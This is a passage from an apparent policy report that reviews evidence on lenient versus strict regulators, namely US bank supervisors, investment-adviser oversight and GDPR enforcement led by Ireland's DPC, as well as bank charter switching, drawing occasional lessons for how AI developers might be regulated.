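Banks have some discretion over when to admit that a borrower won't repay, and federal examiners seem to have made them admit it sooner. Federal supervision probably did not cause more loans to go bad. Some banks responded early, as reported bad loans, expenses and profits began to shift in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived. Capital, which absorbs losses when loans fail, rose by only 0.4% of its average level, and that estimate is only marginally significant. Stricter supervision therefore clearly changed what banks reported but had a much smaller effect on how well they could withstand losses.

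Evidence from the rotation between federal and state examiners may understate the effect of a permanently strict regulator. A bank that expects a federal examiner next year has little reason to dismantle its risk department while a state examiner is in charge. Spending that lasts several years will reflect both supervisors, much as an indivisible safeguard reflects the rules in every market. Only spending that a bank can quickly raise and lower will follow the rotation.

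Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation, a more lasting change. Before it, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks all the time. Afterwards, a federal examiner led only every second examination. The researchers compared banks that entered the rotation with similar nationally chartered banks and savings institutions, whose supervision had not changed. Over the next two years, the rotating banks' ratings improved by 0.081 points relative to the others, and their reported bad loans fell by 0.151 percentage points, about four times the difference between federal and state turns. Capital and profits did not change significantly. The banks faced fewer examinations as well as more lenient ones, so the comparison combines the effects of both. But it again suggests that supervision affects reporting more than capital.

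### Leniency and bank failures

States whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal examiners had more bank failures and more severely distressed banks. Banks in those states had also repaid less of their government bailout money by 2012, and the FDIC sold the assets of failed banks there at steeper discounts.

The same pattern appeared among individual banks. If federal examiners had rated a bank more harshly than state examiners in the past, the bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe trouble. This held after accounting for the bank's average past rating and the size of the disagreement between the two supervisors, regardless of which was harsher.

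These results do not prove that leniency caused the failures. A deep local recession could produce both failing banks and sympathetic examiners. The result for individual banks could also arise because federal examiners are better at spotting trouble that no supervisor could have prevented. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading needs further assumptions. They think the likely link is that lenient supervisors let banks put off fixing their problems.

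They also tested three explanations for the states' leniency.

Concern for the local economy was the best-supported explanation for state supervisors' leniency. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider with a similar fall in house price growth. State supervisors were most lenient when banks were under the most strain, perhaps because closing a bank would reduce local jobs and lending.

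Some evidence suggests that a lack of skilled staff contributed to leniency. States with more experienced examiners were less lenient, and so were states that spent more of their budget on training, although the training result was weak. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the budget per dollar of bank assets made a measurable difference.

The third explanation was that banks had corrupted or captured their supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues named capture by the industry as a partial cause in the abstract of their 2012 draft, but found no support for corruption in the 2013 version. If examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, states whose examiners often left for the financial sector should have been more lenient, but they were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues take these departures as a sign that the examiners were skilled, though that is a guess about what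 the career data measure.

If AI regulators behave similarly, a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue might be most reluctant to act during an industry downturn, when developers are also most tempted to cut safety budgets. The staffing results are a reason not to judge an AI regulator by headcount alone. But the typical bank in this study had roughly $100 million in assets, and a frontier developer has far more money and political influence.

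### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' professional association, sent a highly critical letter about the January 2012 draft (CSBS 2012). The association could not check the calculations because it lacked access to the full set of ratings, so it objected to the study's design and conclusions.

Its main objection to the design was that state and federal examinations are not independent. The two supervisors share information and often send staff to the same examination, and in a joint examination they normally agree on the rating. The agency listed as the lead may only have managed the process. This is probably accurate, but it strengthens the finding, because if both supervisors influence every rating, the measured gap between federal and state turns should be smaller than the gap if each worked alone. Agarwal and colleagues also got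 the same result when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which usually have joint examinations.

CSBS also argued that the comparison doesn't work because too much happens to a bank between examinations. Local economies collapse, fraud comes to light, and supervisors sometimes change a rating without a visit. Such events could seriously distort a study of fifty banks, but with thousands of banks on a fixed schedule, they would bias the result only if they tended to happen more often during one supervisor's turn. CSBS gave no reason in its letter why they would.

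Another objection concerned the FDIC, which supervised most of the banks in the study. According to the letter, the draft itself showed that the FDIC was more likely than the states both to downgrade and to upgrade, which would make it more active but not necessarily stricter. The figures in the 2013 version no longer support this, because the FDIC made 60% of the downgrades but 46% of the upgrades for the banks it shared with the states.

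The state supervisors were more persuasive when they argued that a harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one. A rating requires judgment, and a state examiner may know that a local employer is about to reopen or that a bank's managers have handled worse problems. The evidence on bank failures suggests that the federal examiners were right more often, but it is only a correlation. Banks responded to the stricter federal examiners whether or not those examiners were right, but whether the response made banks safer depends heavily on whether they were.

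CSBS also pointed out that the 2008 crisis began elsewhere. The largest banks, which federal agencies supervise, needed extraordinary help from taxpayers. According to the letter, none of the banks that received the most help ever got a formal enforcement action or appeared on the list of problem banks. Federal supervisors can thus be strict with small banks and lenient with giant ones. This is a reason to doubt that a central AI regulator will be strict with the largest developers just because it is central. The concern applies to the AI Office, which has no small developers of frontier models to supervise.

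### Investment advisers who changed regulator

*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) measures something closer to harm than the bank study, which mostly measures ratings and accounts. The paper examines a change under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis. The act moved midsize advisers, most of which managed between $25 million and $100 million, from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state securities regulators. Larger advisers stayed with the SEC. Both groups still had a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first.

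Complaints against the advisers who moved rose by 30 to 40% of the usual rate, compared with complaints against those who stayed. If ten in every thousand advisers would normally receive a complaint, three or four more would receive one. More of the complaints alleged breaches of fiduciary duty. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources, and among advisers who were farther from their regulator, had past complaints or served less sophisticated clients.

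This study has two advantages over the bank study. The change was permanent, so advisers had time to adjust how they ran their businesses, and the complaints came from clients, so the result doesn't depend on how strictly an examiner fills in a form. Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct because many clients never notice bad advice. That would tend to hide harm among the least sophisticated clients, yet the increase in complaints was largest for advisers who served them.

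The study also suggests that leniency affects some firms more than others. Many advisers presumably behaved well under either regulator because they valued their reputation or had sophisticated clients who would notice bad advice. An AI developer that sells mainly to large companies with their own testing teams might change its safety spending little under a lenient regulator. A developer whose customers cannot judge a model's safety has more room to cut that spending.

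### Web tracking after the GDPR

National regulators all enforce the same GDPR text, but they differ in resources and strictness. Researchers can observe part of companies' response from outside, because when a web page uses another company for advertising, visitor statistics or video, the visitor's browser connects to that company. These connections often transmit personal data, and the GDPR requires firms to limit the personal data they use. Cutting these connections can be expensive, since earlier research found that an advertisement sells for about half as much without the cookie that identifies the visitor.

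For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times in 2018, using a browser that appeared to be in France. The average site connected to 14.5 outside vendors in the two days before the GDPR became enforceable on 25 May, and to 12.4 a week after, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the fall came within days of that date, although companies had known the text of the law for two years. By the end of the year, the average was back to its old level. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) describes a separate study in which tracking on EU websites also fell after the GDPR and recovered within months.

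Regulators fined nobody in this industry during 2018, and their first large fines over cookies came in December 2020. Johnson and colleagues find it plausible that websites cut back because they feared enforcement and relaxed when none came, but they cannot test this directly. The use of vendors had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and continued growth at that rate would explain about a fifth of the recovery. Sites that added consent pop-ups, and might then have felt free to add vendors, explain less than 2%. Only a third of the connections that sites had cut came back, so most of the recovery came from vendors that the site had not used before. The use of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most, was still 6% below its old level in December 2018. This is consistent with regulators' attention having an effect, but an industry-wide average cannot separate that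 effect from other changes in the advertising business.

Comparing strict and lenient regulators would be more informative, but the evidence is weak. Johnson and colleagues measured strictness with a 2008 survey that asked 4,835 data managers at European organizations whether their national regulator was stricter than others in the EU. Germany and Sweden ranked strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece most lenient. They then scored each site based on where its visitors lived. They report that sites under stricter regulators cut fewer vendors at first and restored fewer later, and that the differences were modest, but elsewhere they list the same sites among those with larger initial cuts. When they accounted for other features of the sites, such as popularity and advertising, strictness had no statistically significant effect on either the initial cut or the later recovery.

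This result is weaker evidence against the premise than it appears. The survey was ten years old, and in 2018 the "strict" regulators were fining websites over tracking no more often than the lenient ones. The comparison therefore tests the effect of a regulator's reputation without cases to back it up, and that effect seems to have been small.

One related result was significant. Sites used fewer vendors in weeks when more people searched for information about the GDPR, and this link was about half as strong for sites whose regulator was one standard deviation stricter than average. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites expected lenient regulators to act only when the public was paying attention, and strict ones to act more steadily. If so, a lenient AI regulator might have some effect on developers in the weeks after a widely reported accident and little effect at other times. But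 the searches may reflect news coverage rather than expected enforcement, so this is only a hypothesis.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, set a deadline in spring 2021 after which it would enforce its cookie rules, and websites again cut vendors around that date. The CNIL had also issued new guidance, so clearer rules may explain part of the change.

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, used data from Adobe's website analytics service for 1,084 companies. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users fell by about 12% after the deadline. According to Johnson and colleagues, the size of the effect varied with the same 2008 strictness measure. Johnson says in his literature review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, that several researchers have found such differences. Recorded page views fall when fewer people visit a site, which is a business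 loss, but also when visitors refuse to let the site count them, which may mean that the site is obeying the law. A stricter regulator could affect either, so the differences are hard to interpret as differences in compliance.

### Protection that stops at the border

Strictness has a clearer effect on the web when researchers compare the EU with the rest of the world. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries in January 2025. For the 420 sites that loaded everywhere, they counted connections to companies that track visitors for advertising, analytics or social media. Visits from the EU (Germany and Spain) averaged 4.8 connections per site, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 for visits from the other eight countries.

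Many sites also varied their cookie banners, the notices that tell visitors about tracking or ask for consent, by country. Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. For any other pair of countries, at most one site showed a banner only in those two. In a sample of 36 sites, visitors in Germany who ignored the banner got 48.5% fewer tracker connections than visitors who consented. In California, where the law lets sites track visitors until they object, ignoring the banner reduced connections by only 21%.

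This is a direct measurement of market-by-market compliance, in which a company protects visitors to the same website in some places but not others. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to enforcement, which they rated as high, medium or low in each country. The table shows those ratings alongside what the law requires and how much tracking the researchers found.

| Country | Consent rule | Enforcement rating | Tracker connections per site |
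|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ask first | High | 4.2 |
| Spain | Ask first | High | 5.3 |
| South Korea | Ask first | Medium | Between Spain and Australia |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | Ask first | Low | Between Spain and Australia |
| Canada | Allow objection | Medium | Between Spain and Australia |
| Australia | Allow objection | Medium | 11.2 |
| United States (California) | Allow objection | Medium | 11.7 |

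Germany and Spain, the two countries with a high rating, are also the only two in the study that belong to the EU. They share the GDPR, an older EU directive on cookies and a large common market, so the study cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of the legal text. The rating is based largely on 833 fines from regulators across the EU, worth about €3 billion, rather than on German and Spanish enforcement alone, so it cannot be used to compare strict and lenient regulators within the EU. Yu and colleagues state that they can show only a correlation. Google, whose trackers are among the most common, funded the research.

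Brazil is the best case for separating the two explanations, because its law closely follows the GDPR but its regulator has so far concentrated on data breaches and other basic matters. Fewer than half of the global sites showed a banner to visitors in Brazil, compared with almost three quarters in Germany and Spain. In South Korea, which also requires consent in advance, 76% of popular local sites connected to at least one tracker but fewer than 2% showed a banner. A similar law thus seems to achieve much less without similar enforcement. But Brazil and South Korea also differ from the EU in other ways. For instance, the EU is a richer market than Brazil, so companies have more reason to build a special version of their websites for it. Germany's regional data protection authorities allow a closer comparison, because they all apply the GDPR but have different budgets.

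Among places outside the EU, the enforcement rating doesn't predict tracking. Australia and California have medium ratings and the most tracking, while Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa have low ratings and less tracking. The consent rule probably explains some of this, since sites in Australia and California are allowed to track people who haven't consented. The differences in enforcement may be too small to outweigh the difference in the law.

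The size of the possible fine also affects how companies treat a market. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as a similar site with mostly European visitors, but earns much less from Europe. In the 2018 scans, sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues think the penalty rule may be the reason. Some sites, including those of the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked European visitors altogether, but the researchers found only 42 of these among more than 27,000 sites. The AI Act's revenue-based fines could likewise make developers unusually careful in Europe even if they earn little there, or lead a few to stay away.

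Some protection does extend across borders. The 119 sites with banners everywhere are one example. Goldberg and colleagues may have found another when they used North American visitors to the same sites as a comparison group. Their estimate of the fall in recorded European page views shrank from about 12% to as little as 5%. They take this as evidence that companies had also applied some of their GDPR measures to North Americans, which would make the two groups look more alike. Alternatively, something unrelated to the GDPR may have reduced page views on both continents.

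Websites can cheaply vary their protections by country, because they can detect a visitor's location and load different code. The web studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how an AI developer might treat separable measures, such as a consent notice, an age check or a content filter, but a poor one for safety training.

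## The GDPR one-stop shop

Websites track users differently inside and outside the EU, but the GDPR's one-stop shop usually gives a large technology company a single lead authority, wherever in the EU its users live. The other authorities can object to the lead's draft decisions and can outvote it. The lead authority therefore largely determines how likely a penalty is and how soon it comes, while the authorities together can determine its size.

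### How a case proceeds

A company's lead authority depends on its main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and can put those decisions into effect, that office counts instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, added in 2024 that a central administration qualifies only if it makes these decisions. A company that makes all these decisions in California has no main establishment in the EU, so every national authority can act against it.

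A cross-border case then goes through these steps:

1. Someone complains to their own national authority, which passes the complaint to the lead, or the lead opens an inquiry itself.
2. The lead investigates, hears the company and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where many users live.
3. Those authorities have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
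4. If the lead disagrees with an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. After that, a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority that is not the lead act faster. The authority can impose measures on its own territory for up to three months, and it can also ask the Board for an urgent decision that would apply more widely.

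### Why so many companies answer to Ireland

Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, TikTok and X all have their main establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the cases against the largest platforms. Several of these companies arrived before the European Commission first proposed the one-stop shop in 2012, including Google, which opened its Dublin office in 2003, and Facebook, which chose the city in 2008. Ireland offered a 12.5% tax on trading profits, English-speaking staff and access to the EU market. Amazon chose Luxembourg, which also had attractive tax rules and whose privacy regulator fined it €746 million in 2021. The companies' original choices of location are therefore poor evidence that they were looking for a lenient privacy regulator.

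Later moves are harder to explain with tax, because a company can change its lead authority by reassigning legal responsibility within the group. In January 2019 France's CNIL was able to fine Google €50 million under the GDPR because Google's Dublin office did not yet control how the company used Europeans' data. Google's Irish company took over that responsibility the day after the decision, a change Google had announced weeks before. TikTok made its Irish company responsible for European users in July 2020, during a Dutch investigation. The Dutch authority then fined TikTok €750,000 for a violation that had already ended, and it passed the rest of the case to Ireland.

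Ireland showed TikTok little leniency. It fined the company €345 million in 2023 over children's data and €530 million in 2025 over data transfers to China.

Ireland still has a reason to treat these companies gently, because ten corporate groups pay about half of its corporation tax. State bank examiners in the United States were more lenient when their local economy was weak, and similar pressure could affect a data protection authority. But the DPC is legally independent, and its fines go to the Irish treasury, so the state also gains when the DPC fines a company.

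### From the Irish draft to the final fine

The Board issued nine binding decisions on objections between 2020 and 2023, and eight of them concerned Irish drafts. The table shows three of those cases and one in which no authority objected.

| Case | Start | Irish draft | Final decision | Fine in the draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices | December 2018 | December 2020 | August 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
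| Facebook's legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | October 2021 | December 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta's transfers to the United States | August 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok's transfers to China | September 2021 | February 2025 | April 2025 | No objections | €530 million |

Ireland's regulator investigated whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Eight other authorities objected to the Irish draft decision. In July 2021 the Board found that WhatsApp had broken more provisions than Ireland had identified, and it required a higher fine. It held that regulators should consider a company's turnover when setting the amount of a fine, as well as when calculating the legal maximum, and that the amount should reflect every infringement instead of only the most serious. Ireland's final fine was 4.5 times the top of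 the range it had proposed and 7.5 times the bottom. The Board also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three.

The transfers case followed a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Ireland's draft decision ordered Meta to suspend its transfers of Facebook data to the United States but imposed no fine, because the DPC thought the suspension was enough. A few authorities objected, and the Board sided with them. It told Ireland to impose a fine, starting its calculation at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and to issue an order covering data already in the United States. The resulting €1.2 billion fine made up more than three quarters of the €1.55 billion in fines that the DPC imposed that year, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC imposed fines of €652 million in 2024* (2025).

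Other authorities can thus turn a mild draft into a severe decision, and a recent judgment somewhat extended their influence. In December 2022 the Board had ordered the DPC to investigate whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board could not order new investigations. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025, as the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges. An objection can therefore widen a case that has reached the draft stage, but it cannot affect a case that the lead authority never opens or never finishes.

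The law firm McCann Fitzgerald notes that in 2025 the Board issued no binding decisions under Article 65 or 66, for the second year in a row. The most likely explanation is that the DPC learned what its counterparts would accept. Its 2025 draft decision on TikTok included a fine more than ten times the one it had first proposed for WhatsApp, and none of them objected.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

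The authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which led to final decisions, according to the EDPB (2026). Most of these are small. Ireland reported concluding 208 cross-border complaints that year, 163 of them by amicable resolution, in which the company typically gives the complainant what they asked for.

Ireland had imposed €3.5 billion in GDPR fines by January 2025, compared with €746 million in Luxembourg and about €600 million in France, according to the law firm DLA Piper. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* reports that Ireland also came first in the firm's next survey. The EDPB counted €1.15 billion in fines from all the national authorities in 2025, 46% of it from a single decision against TikTok.

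Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia issued many fines, while some other countries issued fewer but larger ones, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. A small Romanian retailer may be more likely to be punished than an American platform in Dublin, although the platform's fine would be far larger. Neither total fines nor the number of fines measures strictness well, because neither shows how many violations went unpunished.

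Ireland has collected very little of the money it is owed in fines. The yearly figures below come from The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
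| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
| 2025 | €531 million | €125,000 |

The DPC has collected about €20 million of €4.04 billion in fines, or 0.5%. Irish law explains most of the gap. A court must confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it, and an appeal stops collection until the court has decided. A company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The DPC told the newspaper that it considers none of the fines uncollectable.

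A late fine still deters. If a company pays five years late and owes no interest, the fine costs it about 22% less at a discount rate of 5% a year. That saving is useful to the company but far smaller than 99.5%. Appeals weaken deterrence more if courts eventually cancel or reduce the fines, and nobody yet knows whether they will do so for the largest ones.

WhatsApp's fine shows how long this can take. The company challenged the Board's decision in the EU courts and the Irish decision in Ireland. In 2022 the General Court refused to hear the EU challenge, ruling that WhatsApp could contest only the final Irish decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in February 2026 and sent the case back (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). The General Court must now consider for the first time whether WhatsApp broke the rules at issue, more than seven years after the inquiry began.

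### The charge of under-enforcement

noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on the day the GDPR took effect. The decisions on Facebook and Instagram came more than four and a half years later. noyb objected to the substance of the Irish drafts as well as the delay. They would have let Meta treat personalized advertising as part of its contract with users, so that it did not need their consent. The Board rejected that reading.

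The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organization, calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled three quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases. It also criticized the DPC for settling 83% of cross-border complaints amicably; in 2025 the share was 78%. Amicable resolution suits a person who only wants a copy of their data, but it produces no finding that other companies could learn from.

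Other authorities complained too. Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, wrote to the European Parliament in 2021 that his office had sent the Irish DPC more than fifty complaints about WhatsApp, none of which it had closed.

Ireland has replied that its cases are unusually complex, that it has imposed by far the most in fines, and that companies fight it at every stage. Companies do litigate heavily. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024, and a year later the Irish High Court was still hearing arguments about what kind of appeal the law allows. In December 2025 Meta went to court over a preliminary draft in a case about one person's 2018 request for their data. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026) lists 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025 to which the Board was a party. Meta or WhatsApp had brought nine of them, and the DPC itself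 had brought three.

The Board forced up several of the largest fines, which weakens the argument about fines. Complexity and litigation also don't explain why some Irish cases that don't involve a technology giant are just as slow. In October 2019, the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory. It completed its reports in March 2021 but didn't issue a draft decision until December 2025, although no foreign authority had a say in the case. The DPC may have given priority to bigger cases, which would suggest a shortage of staff or money. It had 295 employees at the end of 2025, a budget of €29 million for the year and 87 open inquiries, 53 of them cross-border.

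The DPC issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases in 2025. One imposed a fine, four issued reprimands, and two found that the company had complied. Six of the seven arose from individual complaints, for which a reprimand may well be proportionate. Still, the decisions suggest that a company whose lead authority is in Dublin faces a small chance of a huge fine and a larger chance of a reprimand, which costs it almost nothing.

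Fines are rare across the EU, not only in Ireland. noyb calculated from the Board's statistics that between 2018 and 2023 only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities led to a fine. Many of those cases were trivial or unfounded, so the figure doesn't measure how often real violations are fined. But it is a reason to doubt that moving every Irish case to another country's regulator would have produced many more fines.

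### How other authorities act around the lead

France found the most productive alternative. The one-stop shop does not cover the EU's older directive on cookies, which each country applies through its own law. The CNIL has therefore fined companies directly, without an Irish draft or a vote of the Board:

- In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.
- In the decisions it announced in January 2022, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them.
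- In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the retailer Shein €150 million.

France's highest administrative court upheld the 2020 fines. A company can therefore have a slow regulator for how it uses data and a fast one for how it collects some of that data.

The Court of Justice has left authorities other than the lead less room to act alone under the GDPR itself. In 2021 it ruled on a case that Belgium's authority had brought against Facebook over tracking. It held that an authority that isn't the lead can take a company to court over cross-border use of data only where the GDPR gives it the power to act, as in urgent or purely local cases, and only if it follows the cooperation procedure. The Court also held that the lead must not ignore the other authorities' views.

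Two uses of the urgency procedure had different results. In 2021 Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes and asked the Board to extend the ban. The Board found no urgency and only asked Ireland to investigate. In July 2023 Norway's authority temporarily banned Meta from basing personalized advertising on users' behaviour without valid consent, and soon added a daily fine of one million kroner. That October the Board told Ireland to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Norway had a stronger case because Ireland had already found Meta's advertising unlawful and the company had not fixed the problem.

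Authorities in other fields can act too. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany's competition authority could consider whether Meta had broken the GDPR when assessing whether the company had abused its market power. The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities and cannot contradict their decisions. These routes partly restore the situation in which a company faces one strict and one lenient regulator, but they are narrow and harder for companies to predict than an ordinary inspection.

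### The new procedural regulation

The one-stop shop has drawn criticism for delays and for procedures that differ between countries, as the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains. The EU responded with Regulation 2025/2518, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It standardizes what a complaint must contain and gives the receiving authority six weeks to pass the complaint to the presumed lead authority. The presumed lead then has six weeks to confirm that the case belongs to it or refer the question to the Board.

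The lead must also involve the other authorities sooner. Once it has a preliminary view, it sends them a summary of the main facts, the likely violations and, where it can, the penalties it is considering. They can then argue about the scope of a case before the lead has spent two years on it. A simpler procedure covers routine cases whose scope nobody doubts.

Ordinary investigations should end within 15 months and simple ones within 12, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes that the lead authority can add up to 12 months in complex cases. These limits apply to the draft decision. Of the cases in the earlier table, those on WhatsApp's privacy notices and Meta's transfers would have met the extended limit of 27 months. The Facebook advertising and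 TikTok cases would have missed it by more than a year.

A missed deadline does not invalidate the decision, so a company cannot escape a fine because its regulator was slow. But the law presumes urgency if the lead authority extends the deadline, another authority warns that users need protection, and the lead then misses the extended date. The other authority can act under Article 66 without having to prove urgency, a requirement Hamburg failed to meet. This may be the regulation's most important provision, because it gives a slow authority a reason to finish.

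The regulation does not give any authority more staff or require it to open cases on its own initiative. It also leaves appeals to the courts, where the WhatsApp case has spent most of its time. It does not cover purely domestic cases, such as the one about the hospital laboratory.

It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, and only to complaints and investigations that begin after that date. The first 15-month deadlines will therefore expire in July 2028 at the earliest, and the first extended ones a year later.

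### What companies changed

Regulators' activity is much easier to count than changes in companies' behaviour. Meta's advertising is among the best-documented examples of such changes. From May 2018 the company cited its contract with users as the legal basis for personalized advertising. After Ireland ruled this out at the Board's insistence, Meta switched in April 2023 to claiming a "legitimate interest", which still did not require consent. The Court of Justice cast doubt on that justification in July, and Norway's ban followed within days. In November 2023, five and a half years after it first relied on the contract, Meta began asking European users either to consent or to pay for a version without advertising. Each change Meta made preserved most of its advertising income.

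The €1.2 billion transfers decision changed even less. In July 2023, before Meta had to stop sending data to the United States, the European Commission approved a new agreement with the American government that made such transfers lawful again. WhatsApp responded to its own fine by adding detail to its European privacy policy, and said it was not changing how it used people's data. That was reasonable, since the decision was about transparency, but it was mostly compliance spending.

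Companies move faster when a fix is cheap and each day of delay brings a fine. In its January 2022 decision on Google's cookies, the CNIL gave the company three months to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day after that. In April Google introduced a button for rejecting all cookies, first in France and then across Europe.

Orders to change a practice may deter more than fines do. In its 2025 decision, the DPC ordered TikTok to bring its transfers to China into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the Irish High Court that complying would require relocating thousands of staff and cost billions of dollars, far more than the €530 million fine. TikTok had reason to give a high figure, because it was asking the court to suspend the orders pending its appeal. The court suspended them in November 2025, on condition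 that TikTok tell its users more about the transfers, and the DPC appealed to the Supreme Court.

The DPC also reports changes it obtained without a formal case. Meta now requires outside app developers to verify their business and answer questions about data handling before they get advanced access to users' data. LinkedIn, Meta and OpenAI changed AI products or training plans after the DPC's recommendations, mostly by improving notices, opt-outs and filters. These accounts come from a regulator that wants to show its advice works, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without it.

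Spending figures are rare. In 2023, while the Irish inquiry was under way, TikTok announced a programme to store and protect European users' data that it valued at €12 billion over ten years. Governments were also banning the app from officials' phones at the time, so the GDPR was at most one of TikTok's motives. TikTok maintained throughout the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China, but in April 2025, the month of the decision, it told the DPC that some had been stored there.

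## Choosing a regulator in banking and product approval

Google and TikTok came under Ireland's data protection authority by reassigning responsibility within their corporate groups. An American bank can change its supervisor by switching to a different kind of charter, and a European manufacturer can pick the private company that certifies its products. Enough banks have switched for researchers to compare them with banks that stayed, but nobody has made such a comparison for AI developers.

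### What counts as forum shopping

A firm's choice of location, legal form or approval body is forum shopping only if the firm makes it to get a preferred regulator. Two merging banks with different regulators have to give one up, so a merger that changes a bank's regulator isn't necessarily forum shopping. A firm may also prefer a regulator for reasons other than leniency, such as faster answers, lower fees or a better understanding of its business. If firms shop for leniency, those that switch should be the ones expecting unfavorable decisions from their current regulator, and the new regulator should treat them better than the old one treats similar firms that stayed.

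In a race to the bottom, regulators loosen their standards to attract or keep firms. Firms can move to a lenient regulator without starting a race, for instance if a staff shortage explains the leniency and the regulator gains nothing from new arrivals. Regulators can also race without any firm moving, if each loosens its standards in time to keep its firms. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a race. Better evidence would be a regulator relaxing its treatment of firms that never moved, soon after a rival did the same or a large firm threatened to leave.

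Lawyers also use "forum shopping" for plaintiffs who choose a favourable court. Because the accuser makes this choice, lawsuits tend to cluster in courts that are hard on defendants, even if those courts have little other connection to the disputes. In 2015, patent owners filed more than 40% of American patent suits in the Eastern District of Texas, where few of the companies they sued had their headquarters. The cluster shrank quickly after the Supreme Court narrowed plaintiffs' options in 2017.

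### How American banks change supervisor

Nationally chartered banks answer to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter has both a state and a federal supervisor, the pair that Agarwal and colleagues compared. A bank that switches between the two charters changes all its supervisors at once, and it needs the consent of the new chartering authority but not the old one.

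The authorities have money at stake, because bank fees pay for nearly all of the OCC's budget and most state banking departments charge fees too. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) gives two examples. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost 2% of its budget. New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when Chase Manhattan's successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004.

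Rosen counted 2,298 changes of primary federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, about 85 a year, and a third of them followed mergers. Roughly one bank in ten changed at least once. Managers usually said they wanted new powers, lower compliance costs or easier expansion across the country. Chase's Delaware bank, for instance, switched in 1990 so it could sell insurance.

### Better ratings and more failures

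Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, examined how a bank's CAMELS rating changes after it switches charter, using examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million. Banks rated 3 are examined more often than banks rated 2, often pay higher fees and sometimes face supervisory action. About a third of the national banks rated 3 that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with half of those that switched.

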